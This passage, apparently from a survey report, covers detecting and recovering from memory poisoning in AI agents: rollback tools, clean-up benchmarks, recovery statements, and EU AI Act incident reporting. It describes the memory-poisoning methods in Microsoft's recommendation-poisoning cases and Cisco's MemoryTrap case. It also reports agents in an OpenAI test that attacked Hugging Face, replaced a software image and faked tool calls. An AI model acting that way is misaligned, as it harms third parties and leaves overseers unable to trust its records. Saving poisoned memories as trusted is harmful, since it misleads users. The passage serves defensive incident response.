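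ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to return to the time before a certain update. Su and colleagues tested this feature on two benchmarks of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. ChronoMem picked exactly the right version for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo. For MemoryAgentBench, the paper gives 33.4% in a table and 39.4% in the text. Even counting near misses, the figures were 31.2% on LoCoMo and 58.0% on MemoryAgentBench. A version that is slightly too late could still contain the poison. It is safer for an operator to find the poisoned write in the log and give ChronoMem the number of an earlier version, because ChronoMem restores numbered versions exactly.

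After the rollback, Su and colleagues asked the agent questions that it should answer as if later events had never happened. On a scale that measures overlap with the correct answer, three models scored between 31.3% and 38.5% on LoCoMo. When the researchers left the memory unchanged and only instructed the models to act as if it had been rolled back, they scored between 0.9% and 2.8%. Searching the old conversations without restoring a version gave 19.4% to 28.9%. The results support removing unwanted records from the store rather than telling the agent to ignore them. Instructions to ignore records also worked badly in Shen and colleagues' tests of outdated policies.

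ChronoMem hasn't been tested on poisoned memory, but some of its design choices would matter after an attack. The versions it discards contain both the evidence and good records the operator may want back, so the operator should copy the store before restoring memory. The software updates a separate search index only after restoring the memory, and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. It also leaves outside systems unchanged.

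Restoring a single record is sometimes enough. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI keeps a history of each memory record and can return one to an earlier revision. This would work for M-207, whose wording was correct in April, but it would not change the six derived records. Google's open-source Agent Development Kit can rewind a session to an earlier request, but it does not rewind information that the agent shares between sessions.

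An undo can also fail if the software saved the wrong information beforehand. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes agents that change the software around their own model and write instructions for reversing each change. Of 600 changes, 197 were useful but came with faulty instructions. Four repair methods fixed none of the 197 when limited to the original instruction format. One method fixed 104 of another 120 faulty changes that were known to be reversible. These were changes to software rather than memory, but memory snapshots must also save the information that a later undo will need.

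### Asking the agent to forget

Many users will have neither snapshots nor lineage, and will ask the agent to clean up its memory. Chen and colleagues tested this in MemSecBench, on every combination of agent software, memory system and model described earlier. After the agent had stored the poison, it received one neutral request to forget, which was worded the same way in every case and didn't identify the poisoned content.

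On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases. They kept all the required good records in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about a third of the cases where they dealt with the malicious content, they also lost at least one required good record. An operator who checked only for the malicious content would miss this loss.

The results behind the averages differ widely. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent removed the poison and kept the good records, as a range across three models. The *native* system is the one that comes with the agent software.

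| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 46.3–87.5% | 37.1–51.2% |
| Mem0 | 35.1–86.0% | 31.8–62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8–86.7% | 32.2–55.2% |
| A-MEM | 87.6–93.3% | 21.2–48.9% |

The best and worst results in the whole experiment both came from A-MEM, under different agent software. With A-MEM, GPT-5.5 repaired 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw but 24.0% in Hermes. An operator can't assume that a memory system cleaned successfully in one product will be as easy to clean in another.

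The clean-up request came immediately after the poisoned write, before the agent had used the poison in another task, so no derived records had built up over months of work. Chen and colleagues also compared the store's contents before and after the clean-up but didn't give the agent another task with the repaired memory. In those respects the results are a best case. But the request was unusually vague, and an operator who named the poisoned record would probably lose fewer good ones. A language model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample.

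### Cleaning by source

Munirathinam measured clean-up without an agent's help in PurgeBench, a companion benchmark to the memorywire format. It places 30 poisoned entries in a store and scores a repair with the formula

recovery completeness = harmonic mean(E, U) × R,

where E measures the removal of poison, U the retention of useful records and R resistance to the poison's return. The harmonic mean, 2EU/(E + U), is low whenever either number is low. If a repair removes 80% of the poison and keeps 90% of the useful records, the mean is about 0.85. With an R of 0.5, the final score would be 0.42. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is. A measure of removal alone would have ranked the wipe first.

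Deleting every entry from an untrusted source, the best-performing procedure mentioned earlier, scored 0.64. Filtering for suspicious content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because the poison consisted of plausible false statements rather than obvious commands.

Deletion by source removed four of the benchmark's five classes of poison, including one that Munirathinam calls *laundered*. The laundered entries must therefore still have carried a label that pointed to an untrusted source. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, described at the start, summarising often destroyed that information, so the score of 0.64 depends on software that preserves the label through every rewrite.

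In the remaining class, the poison sat inside a legitimate entry from a trusted source. An example would be a supplier record with a correct delivery address and a false account number. No automatic procedure removed the poison from any of these entries without also destroying the good content. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines suspicious entries from trusted sources so that a person can decide what to keep. It can also preview a clean-up before making any changes.

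Munirathinam wrote the format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and the winning procedure uses the format's source field. The benchmark is also very small. Munirathinam reports the combined score but not its three parts, so it's unclear how much of the missing 0.36 comes from poison that survived, records that were lost, or poison that returned.

### What a recovery claim should state

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey dated 2 October 2026 that draws on 683 papers, notes that one successful attempt proves an attack works, but a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the poison could become active again. It recommends that such a claim state its scope, including any influence that remains unresolved. The survey found little evidence on repairing derived records or on what happens when a repaired agent resumes updating its memory.

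For the supplier incident, a useful statement might look like this. The values are again invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Roots | M-207 as altered on 20 June, and the document that carried the false account number |
| Where the operator looked | the assistant's memory, files and caches from 20 June to 5 October |
| Quality of the lineage | 195 of the 200 later records have known parents |
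| Descendants found | six memory records and one payment file |
| Repairs | four records rewritten from clean sources, two records and the payment file in quarantine |
| Good records lost | three, which staff will enter again |
| Retests | 60 supplier payments in a test copy, none to account 0193, and another 60 after two weeks of normal work |
| Not reached | five records with unknown parents, now in quarantine, and the purchasing team's agent, which keeps no retrieval log |

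The number of descendants found is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the lineage is. A count of six could come from a complete search or be only the first six matches in a broken log. The operator should also list what happened to each descendant, because a quarantined record can still do harm if someone restores it.

The retests should include the task that originally failed and ordinary tasks that depend on the good records. Wang, Yu and colleagues repeated one request after each successful repair, and Uyar ran two further sessions. Neither test was long enough to show whether an overlooked copy of the poisoned memory would end up in new summaries, so the example includes a second round of retests after two weeks.

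The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out. An operator who searched the purchasing agent's memory and found nothing has some evidence that it is clean. If that agent's logs never existed, the operator has no such evidence. Saying "no further copies were found" would make the two cases look the same. The people who rely on the purchasing agent need to know which case applies, since they may have to check its payments by hand.

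## Incident reports and outputs that have left the system

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from poison that researchers planted in systems they controlled. Microsoft and Cisco have each published a report on products in everyday use. Microsoft found companies trying to plant records in people's assistants, and Cisco's researchers showed that an attacker could plant them in a coding agent. Neither report includes an operator's account of tracing the outputs that a planted record influenced.

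### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found a practice it calls *AI recommendation poisoning*. A website's "Summarize with AI" button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves an advertisement as one of the user's preferences. Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services. They traced the trend to freely available tools, including a package with ready-made code for the buttons.

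These were real attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the record or whether any answer changed as a result. It illustrates the risk with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a link clicked weeks earlier. Success varied between assistants and over time, so some of the 50 prompts may never have worked. Microsoft says it has added protections to its Copilot assistant and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur.

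The report includes search queries that help security teams find these links in email and Teams messages. For customers with link scanning, another query lists the users who clicked. An operator can use the results to identify possible roots, with the exact wording and the time of the click, but would still have to check whether the assistant saved the record and then find the later answers that used it. The queries cover 30 days at most, so they would miss a click from two months ago even if the assistant still uses the record.

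Microsoft also advises users to delete suspicious memories and to consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a questionable link. An organisation that wants to trace past answers should copy the entries and their dates before deleting them, because the trace may have to start from a deleted entry.

### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco's report describes a demonstration on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and does not mention any use by real attackers. Claude Code keeps notes in files on the user's computer. The version the researchers tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, the basic instructions that shape how the model responds.

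The attack begins when a user asks the agent to set up an untrusted code project and approves installing its packages. A script in the project then overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changes a setting so that the attacker's text enters the context with every request, and it turns automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it.

The researchers then asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an outside service. The agent recommended writing the key into the shared source code, offered to create the files and gave no warning.

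Anthropic changed version 2.1.50 of Claude Code so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. The change gives memory less authority, but Cisco doesn't say that the update removes poisoned files or restores altered settings. Anthropic also told the researchers that it treats scripts running under the user's account as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A company whose computers were attacked before the update should check the files and settings itself, and review the code its developers wrote with the agent's help. Cisco identified no affected past outputs, since its attack was a demonstration with no victims.

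Cisco's post doesn't use the name MemoryTrap. The name appears in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, whose author took part in the Cisco research. It also appears in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler, who co-wrote Cisco's post. The interview's introduction mentions spread between users and subagents, which the tests in Cisco's post don't cover.

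### Why these cases don't give a rate

A case report can show that an attack works on a certain version of a product, or that somebody is trying it. To calculate how often poisoning succeeds, a researcher would need to know how many assistants encountered the poison and how many of them acted on it without anyone noticing. Microsoft's 50 prompts give neither number. An answer that slightly favours one supplier rarely looks like an incident, so users are unlikely to report it. Security researchers have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that failed.

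Collections of cases introduce new errors. Counting publications instead of incidents would count MemoryTrap three times. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, says that over 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

### Reconstructing what many agents did

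In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation shows how much work it takes to reconstruct what many agents did, although the attack did not involve memory poisoning. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board where some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model usage. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each. They found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent responsible for six more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching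 for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Even with the larger set, the investigators had to estimate when each action took place. The median error in their main test was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The AI analysts also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

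An operator tracing a poisoned record can use the same kind of check. If the bank lists every payment to account 0193, the operator can see whether the run behind each payment is on the list of exposed runs. A run missing from that list would show that the search has gaps. The check works because the bank's list doesn't depend on the agent's logs.

### Deciding which outputs to handle first

The operator should first stop any influenced output that hasn't left yet, such as a payment awaiting release or an email scheduled for the next morning. For the others, the order depends on how much harm each could do, whether anyone can still prevent or undo it, and how quickly that chance is disappearing. A rough formula combines these:

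cost of waiting = I × L × (r₀ − r₁).

Here I is the probability that the poison influenced the output, and L is the loss if nobody intervenes. The chance of preventing or recovering that loss is r₀ if the operator acts now and r₁ if they act later. Waiting therefore adds little expected loss when nobody can reverse the damage, even if L is large, but it may add a lot when a smaller loss can be prevented only today.

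This is a way to organise guesses, and nobody has tested it on real incidents. It also needs two exceptions. Outputs that could injure somebody, or wrongly deny them a job or a benefit, shouldn't wait for an estimate in euros. A fix that takes five minutes doesn't need ranking either, because ranking it would take longer.

### Recall, correction and notice

*Recall* means withdrawing an output before anyone uses it, for example by canceling a bank transfer or taking down a published file. Whether recall is enough depends on who has already obtained the output. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a software image that the company's agents had replaced with their own version. OpenAI looked for signs that any other job had fetched or run the replacement and found none. The agents had also left files on another company's service, and OpenAI saved copies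 for investigators to examine before removing them.

If people have already used the output, the operator can send a correction. It should go to everyone who received the original and identify the wrong statement, because a new report without an explanation may look like a routine update. The operator should also ask recipients to forward the correction to anyone they shared the original with.

A *compensating action* offsets an effect that the operator can't withdraw. For example, the company can compensate for the misdirected payment by paying the real supplier, but it will have paid twice unless it recovers the first sum. MemTX, described earlier, logs which tool actions need compensation and which are irreversible, but a person has to decide what to do about each.

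*Notice* means telling people about a problem they may need to deal with themselves. It's often the only option when the false information is in another organisation's system, because the operator can't edit records there. The operator should include details the recipient can search for, such as the date, the invoice number and the affected field, and ask the recipient to confirm the correction. OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face about credentials they had found in the preserved files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped show that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI now plans to settle in advance who makes decisions about notifying affected parties.

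If an agent reads the recipient's mail, a correction or notice that repeats the false account number could put that number in the agent's memory. Identifying the statement by its date and subject is safer. A supplier who receives an unexpected email about bank details may also suspect fraud, so the operator should telephone a known contact.

*Human review* is for outputs where the poisoned record's influence or the right response is unclear. Advice often falls into this group, because the logs show what the agent recommended but not how much it affected the user's decision. Only the user can explain that, and by October they may not remember a July conversation well. A reviewer needs the original answer, the poisoned record and, where possible, several answers the agent produced without the record.

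### Three outputs on the same morning

Suppose that on Monday 5 October a company discovers three outputs that poisoned records influenced or may have influenced, with a different record behind each. All figures in this example are invented.

| Output | Possible loss | Can anyone still prevent or undo it? | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live API key in code that the team has merged | unknown, possibly large | yes, by disabling the key | compensating action |
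| A report recommending a cloud supplier, with a contract due for signature on Friday | €30,000 | probably, until Friday | notice, then human review |
| The payment of 13 July to account 0193 | €4,200 | probably not | notice to the bank and the supplier |

The operator should replace the key first, because this takes minutes and anyone who can read the code may be able to use the key. Deleting the line from the current code would not be enough, since the repository keeps earlier versions and colleagues have copies on their own computers. After disabling the old key, the operator should check the outside service's logs for unauthorised use. Developers should also review other code from the exposed runs, because insecure code, unlike a known key, may have no distinctive text to search for.

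The contract is the next thing to deal with. The operator estimates a 30% chance that a planted record influenced the recommendation. Acting before the signature has a 90% chance of preventing the €30,000 loss, compared with 20% afterwards, so waiting until after Friday would have an expected cost of 0.3 × €30,000 × 0.7, or €6,300. The manager should hear about the problem on Monday, even though nobody has established that the record changed the report. A colleague can then compare the suppliers without using the agent's report. If the company had already signed, it would need to check the contract's cancellation terms.

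The poisoned memory almost certainly influenced the payment, but the money left twelve weeks ago. If the chance of recovering it is 10% now and 9% next week, waiting a week costs about €42 on average. The operator should still call the bank that day, because a call takes little time and there may be other payments to the same account. The company should pay the supplier and explain what happened. If the supplier has reported the company to a credit agency for late payment, the agency's record also needs correcting.

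The order would have been different on the afternoon of 13 July. The operator would have spoken to the bank first, because the chance of stopping a transfer can fall within hours, and then dealt with the contract due for signature on Friday.

### What the EU AI Act requires operators to report

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

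A provider can't delay its report until counterfactual replays prove a causal link if that link is already reasonably likely. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a full one.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, also lists serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, as serious incidents. It gives a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but that deadline doesn't appear in Article 73. A biased recruitment agent could fall under these rules if poisoned memory led it to reject applicants unlawfully. The invoice assistant probably wouldn't, because it is unlikely to count as high-risk. Its operator would still have to check data-protection law, contracts and any industry rules.

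A company that uses another provider's high-risk system contacts the provider first. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, offers draft guidance and a reporting template. Under the draft, according to Freshfields, the provider's duties pass to the company if it can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and will receive serious-incident reports.

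The postponement of the high-risk rules, described earlier, probably also covers incident reporting under Article 73, although the online copy of the article still shows 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, and Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties. A provider should check the amended law for the starting date.

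Article 73 could also affect the clean-up. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting the poisoned record or rolling back the store might do that, and even quarantine changes what the agent retrieves. A provider that has to act at once should therefore first save a full copy of the memory and logs, and tell the authority what it intends to change.
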